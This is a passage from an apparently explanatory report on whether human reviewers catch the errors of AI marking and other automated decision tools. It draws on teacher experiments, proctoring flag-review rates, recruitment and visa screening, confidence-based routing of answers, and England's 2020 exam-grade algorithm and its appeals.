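AI markers do not always err in the same direction, so reviewers cannot simply allow for a consistent bias. Times Higher Education's *AI tends to mark students’ essays higher than humans* (2026) reports that two versions of ChatGPT typically gave 50 bioscience essays higher marks than human markers did, which fits AlGhamdi's result. But AlGhamdi also cites a study of 4,315 school essays in which the language models were harsher than the humans. In *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats*, Yeadon, Hardy and colleagues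 (2026) tested GPT-5.2, Grok 4.1, Claude Opus 4.5, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Gemini 3 Pro on structured questions, essays and scientific plots. They found that how far the marks could be trusted depended strongly on the task. At least the OpenAI and Anthropic models they tested are older than those in the OpRaise study.

### 1,339 teachers and a wrong mark

These studies measured the software's errors but did not test whether a reviewer would catch them. OpRaise lists that as an open question and notes that work pressure might lead markers to defer to the AI when they should not.

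*Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) reports a preregistered randomised experiment on whether teachers can tell when the machine is wrong. The participants were 1,339 working teachers from across Greece, with about 20 years of experience on average. Each teacher saw one student exercise in their own subject, with five answers and a suggested mark of 5 out of 10, which was always wrong.

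The researchers varied two things at random:

- The direction of the error: in the harsh version, four of the five answers were correct, so the fair mark was 8. In the lenient version only one answer was correct, so the fair mark was 2.
- The label: the suggested mark came either from a colleague or from an AI grading system, according to what the teacher read.

A list beside the exercise told the teacher which answers were correct and which were not. To find the fair mark, a teacher only had to count the correct answers and give two points for each. The teacher then entered the mark that the exercise deserved, and the researchers measured how far it was from the fair one:

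*remaining gap = |teacher's mark − fair mark|*

A teacher who left the 5 unchanged would have a gap of 3, and one who fully corrected it would have a gap of 0. The average gaps were:

| Suggested mark of 5 | Labelled as a colleague's | Labelled as an AI's |
|---|---|---|
| Too harsh (fair mark 8) | 1.38 | 1.58 |
| Too lenient (fair mark 2) | 1.93 | 1.81 |

When the mark was too harsh, teachers corrected it less if they thought it came from an AI rather than a colleague. After adjusting for the teachers' subjects, regions and personal characteristics, Goulas and colleagues estimated the difference between the labels at 0.30 points, with a plausible range of 0.10 to 0.50. That is 22% of the gap under the colleague label. The raw difference in the table is only 0.20 points, or about 14%, so the label fairly clearly had an effect, but the size of the effect is less certain.

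When the mark was too lenient, the label made no significant difference. The estimated effect was −0.11 points, slightly in the AI's favour, but the plausible range of −0.63 to 0.41 includes an effect as large as the one for harsh marks. A separate test that combined both versions did find that the label's effect depended on the direction of the error.

The table also shows that, under either label, about half of the original three-point error remained after an experienced teacher reviewed a harsh mark, and about 60% remained after review of a lenient one. For lenient AI marks, the average remaining gap was 1.81 points, although the paper's introduction describes teachers as fully closing it. Removing the AI label would have reduced the error in the harsh cases by 0.2 or 0.3 points and left well over a point uncorrected.

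Anchoring is an obvious explanation, since every teacher saw the number 5 before choosing a mark. But the experiment cannot show how much of the gap anchoring caused, because no group of teachers marked the exercise without a suggestion. Without one, some teachers might still have given a weak script more than 2. In survey comments, teachers said they consider illness, learning difficulties and family circumstances when they mark. A teacher who gives 4 to a student with one correct answer may be expressing a view about what marks are for rather than missing an error. The result for harsh marks is harder to explain by kindness, which would have pushed those marks up towards the fair one.

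Goulas, Megalokonomou and Tajali (2026), in *Teacher Biases and AI*, registered a separate experiment that does include teachers who mark without any suggestion. They planned to recruit 3,000 teachers to mark real handwritten work. A thousand would have no AI, a thousand an ordinary chatbot, and the rest an assistant set up to give either fair or harsh guidance. The experiment was due to end in July 2026.

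An average gap does not show how many teachers noticed the error. A gap of 1.5 could mean that half of them noticed it and corrected it completely while the other half left the mark at 5, or that all of them noticed it but corrected it only halfway. Training in how to spot errors might help in the first case, but in the second, reviewers would need to be more willing to move away from a mark they already doubt.

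It is unclear whether real reviewers would do better or worse. Errors are harder to find in an essay than in the experiment, because an essay does not come with a list of its correct and incorrect parts. But the teachers in the experiment had little at stake, since the reward was a €0.50 donation to charity and no real student would receive the mark. Half of them finished the survey in about seven minutes. People might take more care over a student they know. Goulas and colleagues think that ambiguity, time pressure and fatigue could either increase reliance on the AI or prompt teachers to judge for themselves.

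The experiment's subgroup findings are its weakest. The extra deference to harsh AI marks was statistically significant among teachers under 51, those with postgraduate degrees, humanities teachers and those who rated their own technological skills highly, but not among their counterparts. A significant result in one group and a non-significant one in another do not show that the groups differ, so these findings do not establish that confident users of technology make worse reviewers. Goulas and colleagues advise caution because some of the estimates overlap.

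The paper also suggests that teachers deferred because a harsh AI seemed competent and responsible. But teachers rated the source's competence only after choosing their mark, so someone who had left the 5 in place might have rated the AI highly to justify that choice. The paper's explanation for the harsh marks also depends on the AI label raising perceived ability, yet the paper reports that teachers rated humans as more able than the AI in both versions.

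### Do people defer to machines or to any advice?

Three other studies, conducted in the Netherlands, found no evidence of automation bias. Participants read a prediction of how well a teacher would perform, along with evidence that contradicted it. Some were told that the prediction came from an algorithm and others that it came from a human expert. Participants were no more likely to follow the prediction when they were told it came from an algorithm.

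The second of the Dutch studies also varied the teacher's ethnic background. Participants were more inclined to follow a prediction of poor performance if the teacher came from a negatively stereotyped minority. The researchers call this selective adherence, the tendency to follow advice more readily when it fits what one already believes about a group. Again, whether the advice came from an algorithm or a person made no significant difference.

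The researchers then repeated the design with 1,345 civil servants and found neither automation bias nor selective adherence. They ran this study soon after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which public authorities had relied on an algorithm that produced discriminatory results. They suggest that the scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination. That is plausible, but the result may instead reflect differences between civil servants and the earlier participants.

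Selective adherence would be a serious problem in schools. A reviewer may accept a low machine mark for a student they expect little from, but investigate the same mark for a favourite. Each decision would seem reasonable by itself, but together the overrides would make marking less fair. An institution that looked only at the override rate would not notice this unfairness.

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether reviewers can stop an AI from discriminating. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 professionals in human resources and banking in Italy and Germany, who made hiring or lending decisions with advice from an AI. Some received advice from a discriminatory AI and others from one programmed to be fair. They were equally likely to follow either one, so the human check did not remove the discrimination. Decisions made with the fair AI showed less gender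 bias, though the participants' own prejudices still affected those decisions.

Participants in this experiment did not separate good advice from bad, but that does not quite show that they followed the AI blindly, as is often claimed. In a conference abstract, Gaudeul and colleagues report that participants followed the advice in 55% of cases. If each decision had two possible outcomes, someone who ignored the AI completely could agree with it about half the time by chance. The Commission's own earlier summary of the experiment (EU Policy Lab, 2024) even described participants as having "largely ignored" the advice. A reviewer can fail to tell good advice from bad either by accepting all of it or by ignoring it.

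Reviewers struggle partly because discrimination seldom shows in a single case. One rejected applicant may well have been the weaker candidate, and the pattern appears only when somebody compares many decisions. The drift towards the middle in the marks for OpRaise's essays is also hard to see in one case. A reviewer who reads a single essay marked at 66 cannot see that the software tends to give the best essays lower marks than human markers do, and may not think to check.

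The professionals' aims mattered too. According to a European Commission report on the same experiment, participants in interviews put their company's interests before fairness and needed guidance on when to override the AI. Some may have noticed a problem without thinking it was their job to correct it. Sterz and colleagues would count this as a failure of fitting intentions, and better detection would not fix it.

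### Why the experiments disagree

Much of the disagreement comes from differences in what the experiments compared. The Dutch study compared an algorithm's advice with identical advice from a human. Finding no difference means that people didn't favour the algorithm, but they may still have followed bad advice from both. In Greece, for example, the AI label made no significant difference, yet most of the error in the lenient marks remained. A finding of "no automation bias" therefore doesn't show that a school's reviewers will catch errors. The Joint Research Centre compared good advice with bad, which is closer to what a school needs to know.

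The type of error also matters. Greek teachers deferred more to the AI when it was harsh, and Dutch participants deferred more to whoever confirmed a stereotype. An average over all errors could hide both effects. Goulas and colleagues suggest that people take harshness as a sign of competence. If so, reviewers would be least likely to question the marks that hurt students most. Students rarely complain about lenient errors, so any that a reviewer lets through will probably stand.

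Whether reviewers notice the machine's errors probably depends partly on their working conditions. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) describes two opposite tendencies in earlier research: automation bias, or relying too much on the machine, and algorithm aversion, or rejecting an algorithm's advice even when the evidence shows that it is more accurate than a person. Which one dominates seems to depend on the type of task and how much of it the machine does. Complex tasks and time pressure may increase over-reliance, while having to answer to others for a decision reduces it. An anonymous marker with a long queue of scripts is therefore at greater risk of over-reliance than a class teacher who must explain the mark to a parent.

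The experiments in Greece, the Netherlands, Italy and Germany also all showed reviewers the incorrect output. They therefore provide no evidence on how well reviewers deal with another form of automation bias, in which people fail to act because the software did not alert them. In proctoring, the software might never flag a candidate who is cheating. In marking, the engine might score an answer wrongly but with high confidence, so that the script never reaches a human.

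### Knowing the subject and knowing the software

Competence here means knowing both the subject and how the software fails, but institutions often treat the two as one. The Greek teachers knew the subject, since they taught it, and they had the correct answers in front of them, but they still left about half of the error in place.

AlGhamdi's exam shows what the second kind of knowledge looks like. Claude and AlGhamdi gave identical marks on 99% of the multiple-choice answers but on only 55% of the drawings. AlGhamdi also identified three faults that came up repeatedly:

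- The AI gave credit for the right keywords when the student had not shown any understanding of the idea.
- It sometimes read a crossed-out multiple-choice answer as the student's final choice.
- It sometimes judged a drawing by the notes that the student had written around it.

A reviewer who knew this could ignore most of the multiple-choice marks, look for crossings-out, and spend their time on drawings and on answers that contain the right terms. An expert in computer graphics who had never used the software would have no reason to start there. The AI's comments would have been a poor guide, particularly for the drawings. Where a student had lost marks on a drawing, AlGhamdi judged only 27% of the AI's explanations accurate, though this is based on just 11 cases.

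AlGhamdi also cites work that found a different pattern in 252 thermodynamics exams marked by GPT-4, an older OpenAI model. When GPT-4 passed a student, it was right about 95% of the time, but it passed only about half of the students who deserved to pass. With software like that, a reviewer should concentrate on the fails. In AlGhamdi's own exam, where the AI's marks were too high, checking the students who had narrowly passed would make more sense.

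Knowledge of a model's faults does not transfer well between universities. The same three models gave the same degree class as human markers in 63% of cases at Cambridge and 35% at Manchester Metropolitan. OpRaise recommends that each university test the software on its own assessments before using it. The knowledge also goes out of date, because a new version of a model can remove old faults and introduce others. A supplier's accuracy figure, or a reviewer's experience with last year's version, is therefore a weak basis for deciding which marks to check.

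The ICO's draft guidance says reviewers should understand the software. But an institution could meet Ofqual's definition of an assessor, or Anthropic's 2025 policy, by appointing a good history teacher who doesn't know how the marking engine fails.

### Does training help?

Nearly everyone who writes about these failures recommends training. Goulas and colleagues want teachers to learn about bias and common error patterns, and OpRaise recommends training in AI for all staff and students. Neither study tested whether such training works.

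The closest evidence is discouraging. Walter (2023), a policy brief on the EU's AI Act, describes an online experiment in which participants could not identify and improve an algorithm's incorrect recommendations. An article in The Parliament Magazine reports that people did not learn to disregard poor recommendations, even after they were told how the algorithm worked and had used it for several rounds. The two accounts may refer to the same experiment, so they should not count as separate confirmations. The article also mentions successes, such as child welfare experts who corrected mistaken advice.

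A reviewer could understand in general terms how a language model produces text and still not know that it misreads crossed-out answers. Using the model repeatedly may not teach them this either, because a reviewer who accepts a wrong mark usually never finds out that it was wrong. Practice on marks known to be wrong would at least provide that feedback, which is a good reason to prefer it to a general course on AI.

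The findings on Dutch civil servants are a little more encouraging, if the researchers are right that the scandal made them more careful. But a national scandal is a much stronger reminder than an annual training session, and the scandal's effect might fade.

Training will probably help most with errors that a reviewer can recognise once they know what to look for, such as a misread answer or credit given for a keyword without understanding. It is likely to help less with an essay that should have scored 74 and got 67, because there is no single mistake on the page to find. To catch that, the reviewer has to read the essay properly and decide what it is worth before seeing the machine's mark, as in parallel marking.

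## How much time does a proper check take?

A reviewer who reads an essay properly and decides what it is worth has, in effect, marked it. Institutions often buy marking software to avoid that work, so every careful check uses up some of the time the software saves.

### When the saving disappears

A simple formula shows the trade-off:

*time saved per script = human marking time − (share of scripts checked × time per check)*

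Copeland (2026), in *The risks of letting AI mark assessments and give feedback*, gives the example of an instructor who reads 50 essays of 1,500 words and writes 200 words of feedback on each. That comes to 85,000 words, nearly the length of George Orwell's *1984*, and the students wrote 75,000 of them. Software can draft the feedback, but a reviewer who wants an independent view of the essays still has to read them.

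At 250 words a minute, a 1,500-word essay takes six minutes to read. Suppose that judging it and writing comments take another six, so marking takes 12 minutes. The saving then depends on the check:

- If a reviewer fully re-marks one essay in ten, the saving is 12 − (0.1 × 12) = 10.8 minutes per essay.
- If a reviewer spends four minutes on every essay, the saving is eight minutes, but the reviewer has not had time to read to the end.
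- If a reviewer spends eight minutes on every essay, reading it all but leaving the comments to the software, the saving is four minutes.
- If every essay gets a 12-minute check, the saving is zero.

The result can be negative, because a reviewer may also have to read the software's explanation and refer disagreements to a colleague. The formula also leaves out the work of establishing that the software marks well enough to use. Ofqual cites researchers who found this work "time consuming and costly" for generative AI, even though producing the marks took little effort.

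### Five ways to combine people and software

Ofqual's working paper from January 2026 compares five marking designs. The table applies the formula to 1,000 of the essays above, which would take one person 200 hours to mark. The numbers of essays that need checking are invented.

| Design | Human work | Hours | Hours saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI marks, a human checks a sample | 100 essays at 12 minutes | 20 | 180 |
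| AI marks, a human reviews every script | 1,000 essays at 12 minutes | 200 | 0 |
| Parallel marking | 1,000 essays at 12 minutes, then 100 large differences at 12 minutes | 220 | −20 |
| AI marks most scripts, a human marks flagged ones | 200 essays at 12 minutes | 40 | 160 |
| AI marks some criteria, a human marks the others | 1,000 essays at 9 minutes | 150 | 50 |

Checking a sample takes the least time. It can reveal a fault that affects many scripts, but errors in the 900 unread essays stand unless somebody acts on what the sample shows. If a fault affects ten of the 1,000 essays, a random 100 will include at least one of them about 65% of the time, and the reviewer still has to notice it. According to Ofqual, if nobody can explain a wrong mark, people might have to re-mark everything. In this example, that would use up the 180 hours saved. If they can explain it, they might re-mark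 only the affected scripts, but they would then be judging those students by slightly different criteria from the rest. Ofqual adds that the exam body would carry a large burden of proving the marks valid, reliable and unbiased, with no consensus yet on how much evidence is enough.

A human who reviews every script could in principle find any error, but Ofqual sees no gain in efficiency from this design and warns of anchoring and uncritical review. A quicker review would save time mostly by skipping the reading. Even a full-length review does not remove anchoring if the reviewer has already seen the machine's mark. Ofqual thinks the design could produce useful data for developing automated marking. Those data would need careful handling, because anchored reviewers agree with the software too often, which makes it look more accurate than it is.

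Parallel marking avoids anchoring, according to Ofqual. It takes slightly longer than having one person mark everything, so it saves time only where two people already mark each script, in which case it would cut marking time from 400 hours to 220. It can also expose human errors, which a review of the machine's marks would not. It misses errors that the human and the machine share, and those too small to trigger an investigation. Ofqual wants exam bodies to monitor whether large differences arise more often for some groups of students, for example because of language patterns unrelated to what the exam tests. Whoever settles a difference must also be confident in weighing a human mark against a machine's.

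The student's grade can also depend on how the two marks are combined. Ofqual describes one version in which a large difference sends the script to a second human, and another that averages the two marks. Suppose a human correctly gives an essay 72, a first, and software that halves every essay's distance from 60 gives it 66. The average is 69, an upper second, and the six-mark difference would not be investigated if the threshold were ten. If the human mark stands unless the difference is large, the student keeps the first.

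Routing flagged scripts to humans can save nearly as much time as sampling and directs human effort to where errors are more likely, but it misses errors in scripts that aren't flagged. Whether the machine's mark influences the human marker's depends on whether the marker sees it first. Ofqual's main concern is fairness, because some students would get a human mark and others a machine mark, and in practice the two would be based on slightly different criteria. It says exam bodies would need to explain this carefully and keep checking that the right scripts are flagged and that flagging works equally well for different groups.

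In the last design, the AI marks some assessment objectives and a human marks the others. The human still has to read the whole essay, so handing over half the criteria does not halve the time. Ofqual warns that the two marks could reward the same quality twice. This design has the advantage over routing that it treats every student the same, but nobody is assigned to check the AI's marks. Splitting an exam by question would save more time than splitting an essay by criterion. In AlGhamdi's graphics exam, for instance, software could have marked the multiple-choice answers, where it almost always agreed with the instructor, while a person marked the drawings.

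Sampling and routing save the most time in this example, but both leave most students with a mark from the AI alone. Ofqual's ban on AI as sole marker therefore seems to rule them out for regulated qualifications in England, at least for now.

### What reviewers do when there is too much to review

The table assumes that reviewers do the checks they are supposed to do. Remote proctoring is a good test of that assumption because suppliers for years sold software that flagged suspicious behaviour and left schools to review the flags.

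ProctorU (2021), a large proctoring company, estimated that reviewing the recordings of a one-hour exam for 150 students could take nine hours. That is 3.6 minutes per student, enough to watch only a small part of the footage at normal speed. Watching all of it would take 150 hours. ProctorU also found that schools and testing authorities reviewed only about 11% of the sessions its software had flagged. In May 2021, it announced that it would stop selling services that relied only on AI.

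ProctorU had a commercial reason to publicise the figure, since it was moving customers to services that included its own human proctors. It also cited a University of Iowa audit as showing that faculty had reviewed just 14% of flagged sessions, but that figure applies to only some of the courses. Miller (2020), in *Iowa universities plugging holes in massive transition to online*, reports that the university's online education department had offered to review alerts from Proctorio, another company's software, for instructors. In autumn 2019, 73% of instructors declined, and 14% of the alerts in their courses were reviewed. In courses where the department did the reviewing, the rate was over 90%. If every course had produced the same number of alerts, the overall rate would have been about 35%.

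Comparing the two numbers is more useful than looking at either alone, because both groups of courses used the same software at the same university. In one group, people with other work reviewed the alerts as an extra task, while in the other, reviewing them was somebody's job. The Iowa Board of Regents' *Internal Audit Reports Issued* (2020) recommended procedures for reviewing the alerts consistently, and the university made review by the department the default.

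The Iowa auditors worried that cheating would go undetected if nobody reviewed the flags. The digital rights group EFF worried that instructors were punishing students without watching the recordings, and took the low review rates as evidence. The rates do not show this, because an instructor who never opens a flag may also take no action on it. EFF also describes a California bar exam in which ExamSoft's proctoring software flagged over 3,000 people, more than a third of those who took it. After further review, the State Bar cleared 98% of them and implicated 47. A reviewer would have to work through more than 60 of these flags to find one that held up, which makes it tempting to stop looking carefully. But accepting every flag without review would have meant accusing thousands of innocent people.

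ProctorU now reviews sessions itself. Its parent company, Meazure Learning, promises in *Convenient and Flexible Online Test Proctoring* that a certified proctor reviews every session, live or afterwards. For its recorded service, Record+, it says its proctors do this within 72 hours. However, according to Chest's *Meazure Learning*, a purchasing agreement for UK and Irish universities that ran from May 2023 to April 2026 introduced an option for institutions to review automatically proctored exams themselves, as under the older arrangement.

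Prices give some idea of how much human time each service includes. Oklahoma State University's *Meazure/ProctorU* lists live proctoring, which students pay for, at $17.64 for an exam of up to an hour, plus $5.51 for each further hour. Record+, in which a person reviews a recording afterwards, costs $6.61 per exam regardless of length. This pricing suggests that the reviewer does not watch the whole recording.

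Recruiters face a similar problem with job applications. *Recruitment Rewired* (Carter, 2026) reports that the ICO gathered evidence from over 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026. Most believed that their automated tools only supported human decisions, because hiring managers had to review the scores and select candidates by hand. The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* reports frequent evidence that managers were unlikely to look at the scores or answers of low-scoring candidates. In its case study, software rates candidates red, amber or green. The manager is trained to review every score but concentrates on the greens and only glances at the reds before rejecting them. The ICO counts those rejections as solely automated decisions, even though the manager enters them.

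The number of applications explains much of this. The ICO's *Key findings* describes a company that receives about 10,000 applications for 100 roles. Reviewing each for five minutes would take over 830 hours, or about 20 weeks of one person's full-time work. A manager can fill all 100 roles from the candidates rated green and never learn that a red rating was wrong. The candidates who most need someone to notice an error therefore get the least attention. However, the ICO studied employers' processes, not candidates' outcomes, so it did not measure how many rejections were wrong.

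At the Home Office, which decides UK visa applications, the neglected cases were probably the easy approvals. Its "streaming tool" rated applications red, amber or green for risk. EIN's *Independent Chief Inspector of Borders and Immigration calls for greater transparency* reports that inspectors were confident that officials assessed red applications individually rather than refusing them automatically. They were less sure about the green ones. Officials had a "daily expectation" of how many cases to decide and little capacity for quality checks, and staff in Croydon told inspectors that the grant rate was 99.5%. A rate that high could mean that the tool identified safe cases very well, or that officials had stopped looking for reasons to disagree with it.

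The Home Office suspended the streaming tool in 2020 after a legal challenge and replaced it with one that routes work to officials. EIN reports that a unit with just over 1,400 staff processed over 1.29 million visit visa applications in the first nine months of 2022. That is about 920 applications per employee, though not every employee would have been deciding cases. ICIBI, the inspectorate, found that the new tool generally sent applications to the right grade of decision-maker. Routing is a more modest task than rating an applicant's risk, and it does not give the official a likely answer.

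### When sampling and targeted checks work

Institutions can check some scripts instead of all of them. A random sample is efficient for finding faults that affect many scripts, provided the institution will re-mark the rest if the sample reveals a fault. Targeted checks can also correct individual results without the time needed to review every script, but only if the errors are concentrated in the selected scripts and reviewers spend enough time on them.

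*CHiLLER* (Raikote, Randl and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for targeting a teacher's checks. The system marks short answers with a language model, calculates its confidence in each mark, and sends the teacher the answers with confidence below a chosen threshold. The researchers tested it on answers from a master's course in data mining at Stockholm University that a teacher had already marked. Of 180 test answers, the system would have sent the teacher 29, including nine of the 12 on which its mark differed from the teacher's by at least two. A random 29 would have included about two of those 12.

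Checking more answers brings quickly diminishing returns. A higher threshold would have sent the teacher 53 answers instead of 29, but the 24 extra checks would have found only two more large errors, for a total of 11. Smaller errors were also harder to target. By the researchers' figures, the model's mark differed from the teacher's on about 46 of the 180 answers, and only 19 of these were among the 29 sent to the teacher. The test also did not measure whether a teacher would correct the errors. The interface shows the teacher the model's mark, so the teacher could anchor on it and leave some errors uncorrected.

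Counting only the 29 checks also greatly overstates the saving. Before the system could mark those 180 answers, it needed 657 teacher-marked answers from the same exam to adapt the model and another 139 to calibrate its confidence. Including the 29 it sent back, the teacher would have marked 825 of the exam's 976 answers, so the software would have saved about 15% of the marking. A much larger exam could spread the initial work over more students, so this kind of targeting suits a national exam better than a single university course.

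The filter must also work on the exam in question. *When Can We Trust LLM Graders?* (2026) explains that a confidence score of 0.8 is useful only if marks given that score are right about 80% of the time, and finds that models' scores tend to cluster near the top of the scale. Raikote and colleagues found that settings from earlier years of the same course made their model overconfident on the new exam. In their earlier study, *CHiL(L)Grader*, which used three sets of short answers, the system could mark between 35% and 65% of answers automatically at a standard the researchers considered expert-level, so a school could not know in advance how much work it would save.

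Confidence thresholds can also miss their accuracy targets. *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models* (2026), which is not specifically about marking, reports that one method automated 62% of a workload with 95% accuracy. Another method, set to reach 97% accuracy, achieved 94.2% on new data, so it let through nearly twice as many errors as intended.

Software can also select answers for human review by score instead of confidence. *Artificial-Intelligence Grading Assistance for Handwritten Components of a Calculus Exam* (2025) describes sending every answer with a low AI score to a human, because earlier studies had found that AI markers reject correct work more often than they accept incorrect work. This protects students from marks that are too harsh, unlike the recruiters' habit of looking mainly at the top candidates. But it would do little to catch marks that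 are too generous, and if many students do badly, humans have to check a large share of the scripts.

Some errors will pass any filter. When Raikote and colleagues tested answers that asked for full marks, a version of the model with too little training on the course gave full marks with maximum confidence. An institution therefore also needs to check a random sample of the answers that the filter lets through. One small exam will provide little evidence. The Stockholm system made three large errors among the 151 answers it accepted, so a random check of 15 would have had only about a 27% chance of including at least one.

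## Is the reviewer allowed to overrule the machine?

A reviewer who has time to find a wrong result may still lack the power to change it. In England in 2020, teachers estimated their students' exam grades, but in most cases a statistical model set the final grade and the teachers could not overrule it.

### How a school's past results became its students' grades

Because of the coronavirus pandemic, the government cancelled that summer's exams, including GCSEs, which students take at 16, and A levels, which they take at 18 and which universities use to select applicants. Ofqual asked schools for the grade each student would most likely have achieved in each subject and a ranking of the students in that subject. At least two members of staff had to sign off these judgements, and the head of the school had to declare them correct.

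Exam boards then applied Ofqual's standardisation model, which did not use machine learning. People chose the formula, and it ran on percentages from earlier years' results. Ofqual's *Awarding GCSE, AS, A level, advanced extension awards and extended project qualifications* (2020) explains the method, which for A levels worked roughly like this:

1. Calculate what share of the school's past students in the subject got each grade or better.
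2. Use national data to work out how students with similar GCSE results usually do in the subject.
3. Use those national figures to predict grades for the school's past students and for its current ones. The gap between the predictions shows whether the current group is stronger or weaker.
4. Adjust the school's past results by that gap, making a smaller adjustment if some students' GCSE results are missing.
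5. Give out the resulting grades in the order of the teachers' ranking.
6. Adjust the grade boundaries nationally to keep overall results in line with predictions. The students closest to a boundary are the first to move up or down.

The fourth step uses this formula, in which the match rate is the share of students with GCSE data, taken from whichever group has less of it:

*predicted share = past share + match rate × (prediction for current students − prediction for past students)*

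In Ofqual's worked example, a school has 35 students in a subject, and 6.7% of its past students got the top grade, A\*. The national figures predict an A\* for 5.2% of the past students and 6.5% of the current ones, and the match rate is 0.89. The predicted share of A\*s is therefore 6.7 + 0.89 × (6.5 − 5.2), or about 7.9%. That is 2.8 students out of 35, so the top three students in the ranking get an A\*. By the same method, the student at the bottom gets a U, a fail.

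The teachers' estimated grades do not appear in this calculation. They counted only in small groups, where past results are a poor guide. Ofqual measured the size of a group with an average that stays low if either number is low:

*group size = 2 ÷ (1/current students + 1/past students)*

If the group size was below 5, the teachers' grades stood. If it was above 15, Ofqual used only the model, and in between it blended the two. A school with eight current students and 24 past ones would have had a group size of 12, giving the teachers' grades a weight of 30%. Judging by Ofqual's figures for 2019, about 80% of A-level entries were in groups where the teachers' grades had no weight.

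A teacher's estimate could therefore decide the result in a class of four but have no effect in a class of 30. This probably helped private schools, which tend to have smaller classes. The share of A-level grades at A or A\* rose by 4.7 percentage points at independent schools but by only 0.3 points at sixth-form and further education colleges. Ofqual noted that changes also differ between types of school in a normal year.

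The day before A-level results came out, Ofqual's *Response to the Secretary of State's announcement of 12 August 2020* (2020) said that every grade was based on teachers' judgements, either wholly or in combination with statistics. That was true of the ranking, but a parent could easily have thought that the teacher's grade also counted towards the result. Information Rights and Wrongs' *A-levels and data protection* (2020) pointed out that Ofqual's denial that it used automated decision-making appeared to conflict with its own privacy assessment.

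### Why the best student could not get an A\*

Suppose a school entered 20 students for A-level physics in each of the past three years, and none of them got an A or A\*. This year's 20 students have GCSE results similar to those of the earlier students, and there is no national adjustment at the end.

| Grade | Past students | Share | Ranks that get this grade now |
|---|---|---|---|
| A\* or A | 0 | 0% | None |
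| B | 6 | 10% | 1–2 |
| C | 24 | 40% | 3–10 |
| D | 18 | 30% | 11–16 |
| E | 12 | 20% | 17–20 |

The teacher believes the top-ranked student would have got an A\*, but the student gets a B. The teacher cannot rank the student any higher, and the estimated grade makes no difference because the group has 30 students.

Outstanding GCSE results would have helped, but not enough for an A\*, because the student's own record entered the calculation only as a small change to the prediction for the class. In Ofqual's example of the national figures, students in the top tenth for GCSE results had a 36.1% chance of an A\*, compared with 1.1% for those in the fourth tenth. If the only difference from earlier classes were that one student came from the top tenth instead of the fourth, the class's predicted number of A\*s would rise from zero to 0.35, which rounds down to zero. The predicted number of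 grades at A or above would rise to 0.66, enough for one A.

Improving schools got no credit for the trend either. Ofqual had a reasonable statistical argument for this. In an earlier analysis of GCSE results, only 0.8% of schools and colleges had improved by more than the national average change in both 2015 and 2016, so a recent improvement was a weak basis for predicting another. But a teacher at one of the few schools that were improving had no way to add that information to the model.

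### Who could appeal

The model lowered 39.1% of the A-level grades that teachers had submitted, or about 281,000 of 718,276. It raised 2.2% and left 58.7% unchanged. Ofqual emphasised that 96.4% of the final grades were within one grade of the teacher's. However, that figure includes the 35.6% of grades that the model lowered by one, and a student can lose a university place over a single grade.

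Students could not appeal for themselves. According to Ofqual's *Student guide to appeals and malpractice or maladministration complaints* (2020), only a school or college could do so, and a student whose school refused could only ask someone else there to reconsider. The school could ask the exam board to correct a mistake in the data it had submitted. It could also appeal if it believed that:

- the exam board had used the wrong data or had made a mistake in communicating the grade;
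- the school's past results were not a reliable basis for predicting its results in 2020.

Ofqual's *Appeal arrangements for AS, A levels and GCSEs* (2020) gave examples of what could make a school's past results unreliable: a change from single-sex to mixed admissions, a significant change in leadership, or a fire or flood that affected one year's results. A school could also appeal if the model had affected unusually able students because they did not fit the school's recent pattern. The physics student might therefore have had a case, but the school would have needed evidence that its past results were a poor guide. It could not appeal on the ground that it trusted the teacher's estimate.

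Ofqual gave two reasons for not allowing appeals against the teachers' grades or rankings. It believed that nobody was better placed than the teachers to judge how a student would have done. It also reasoned that if one student moved up the ranking, others would move down and would need a chance to appeal. These are good reasons not to let an outsider overrule a teacher, but they do not explain why a teacher could not challenge the model. If teachers were the best judges of their students, their disagreement with a calculated grade was at least a reason to review that grade.

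Nobody at the exam boards could easily have done this instead. In a normal year, senior examiners look at students' work before they recommend grade boundaries. In 2020 there were no exam scripts, so the boards set the boundaries from the statistics alone.

The rules changed within days of A-level results coming out on 13 August. On 15 August, Ofqual published criteria for using mock exam grades in appeals, and then withdrew them. At a later hearing, the chair of the House of Commons Education Committee suggested that perhaps no one clear authority was making the final decision.

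On 17 August, the government and Ofqual abandoned the calculated grades except where they were higher than the teachers' grades. The same rule applied to the GCSE results due later that week. Taylor (2020), in *Statement from Roger Taylor, Chair, Ofqual*, apologised and acknowledged that expecting schools to appeal against incorrect grades had burdened teachers. The education secretary, Gavin Williamson, said in the Department for Education's *GCSE and A level students to receive centre assessment grades* that there was more unfairness than an appeals process could reasonably resolve.

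The number of lowered grades supports Williamson's point. If schools had contested only one in ten of the lowered A-level grades, exam boards would have had to decide about 28,000 cases while universities were filling their places. An appeals process designed for occasional mistakes could not have coped when the model's grades differed from teachers' grades in about two of every five cases.

### Why an institution might limit overrides

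Ofqual had good reasons not to let each school decide its own students' grades. In the research it reviewed, teachers' predictions were too high in about a third of cases, right in about half and too low in about a sixth. In 2011, teachers at schools using one exam board predicted that 77% of 332,300 GCSE English students would get a C or better, but only 65% did, a difference of about 40,000 students.

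The same thing happened in 2020, when the teachers' grades would have raised the share of A-level results at A or A\* from 25.2% in 2019 to 37.7%. Almost all the teachers Ofqual interviewed had generally predicted how their students would do on a good day. That is a natural way to treat one student, but some students have a bad day in any real exam, and predictions based on good days don't account for that.

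Grade inflation is unfair to students from other years who compete for the same places, and differences between schools are unfair to students within the same year. Suppose two equally good students apply for one university place, and a cautious school estimates a B for one while a generous school estimates an A for the other. The cautious school's honesty harms its own student. No teacher can correct this alone, because each sees only one school's estimates. Ofqual also had evidence for trusting teachers' rankings more than their grades, since the recent studies it cited found correlations of 0.76 to 0.85 between teachers' estimates and actual results.

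Some people also feared that schools would favour their own students in the rankings over private candidates, who often sit exams at a school that has not taught them. Ofqual therefore had the exam boards calculate the other students' grades first and fit the private candidates in afterwards. A general power to override the model would have given schools many more opportunities to favour particular students and exposed teachers to pressure from parents.

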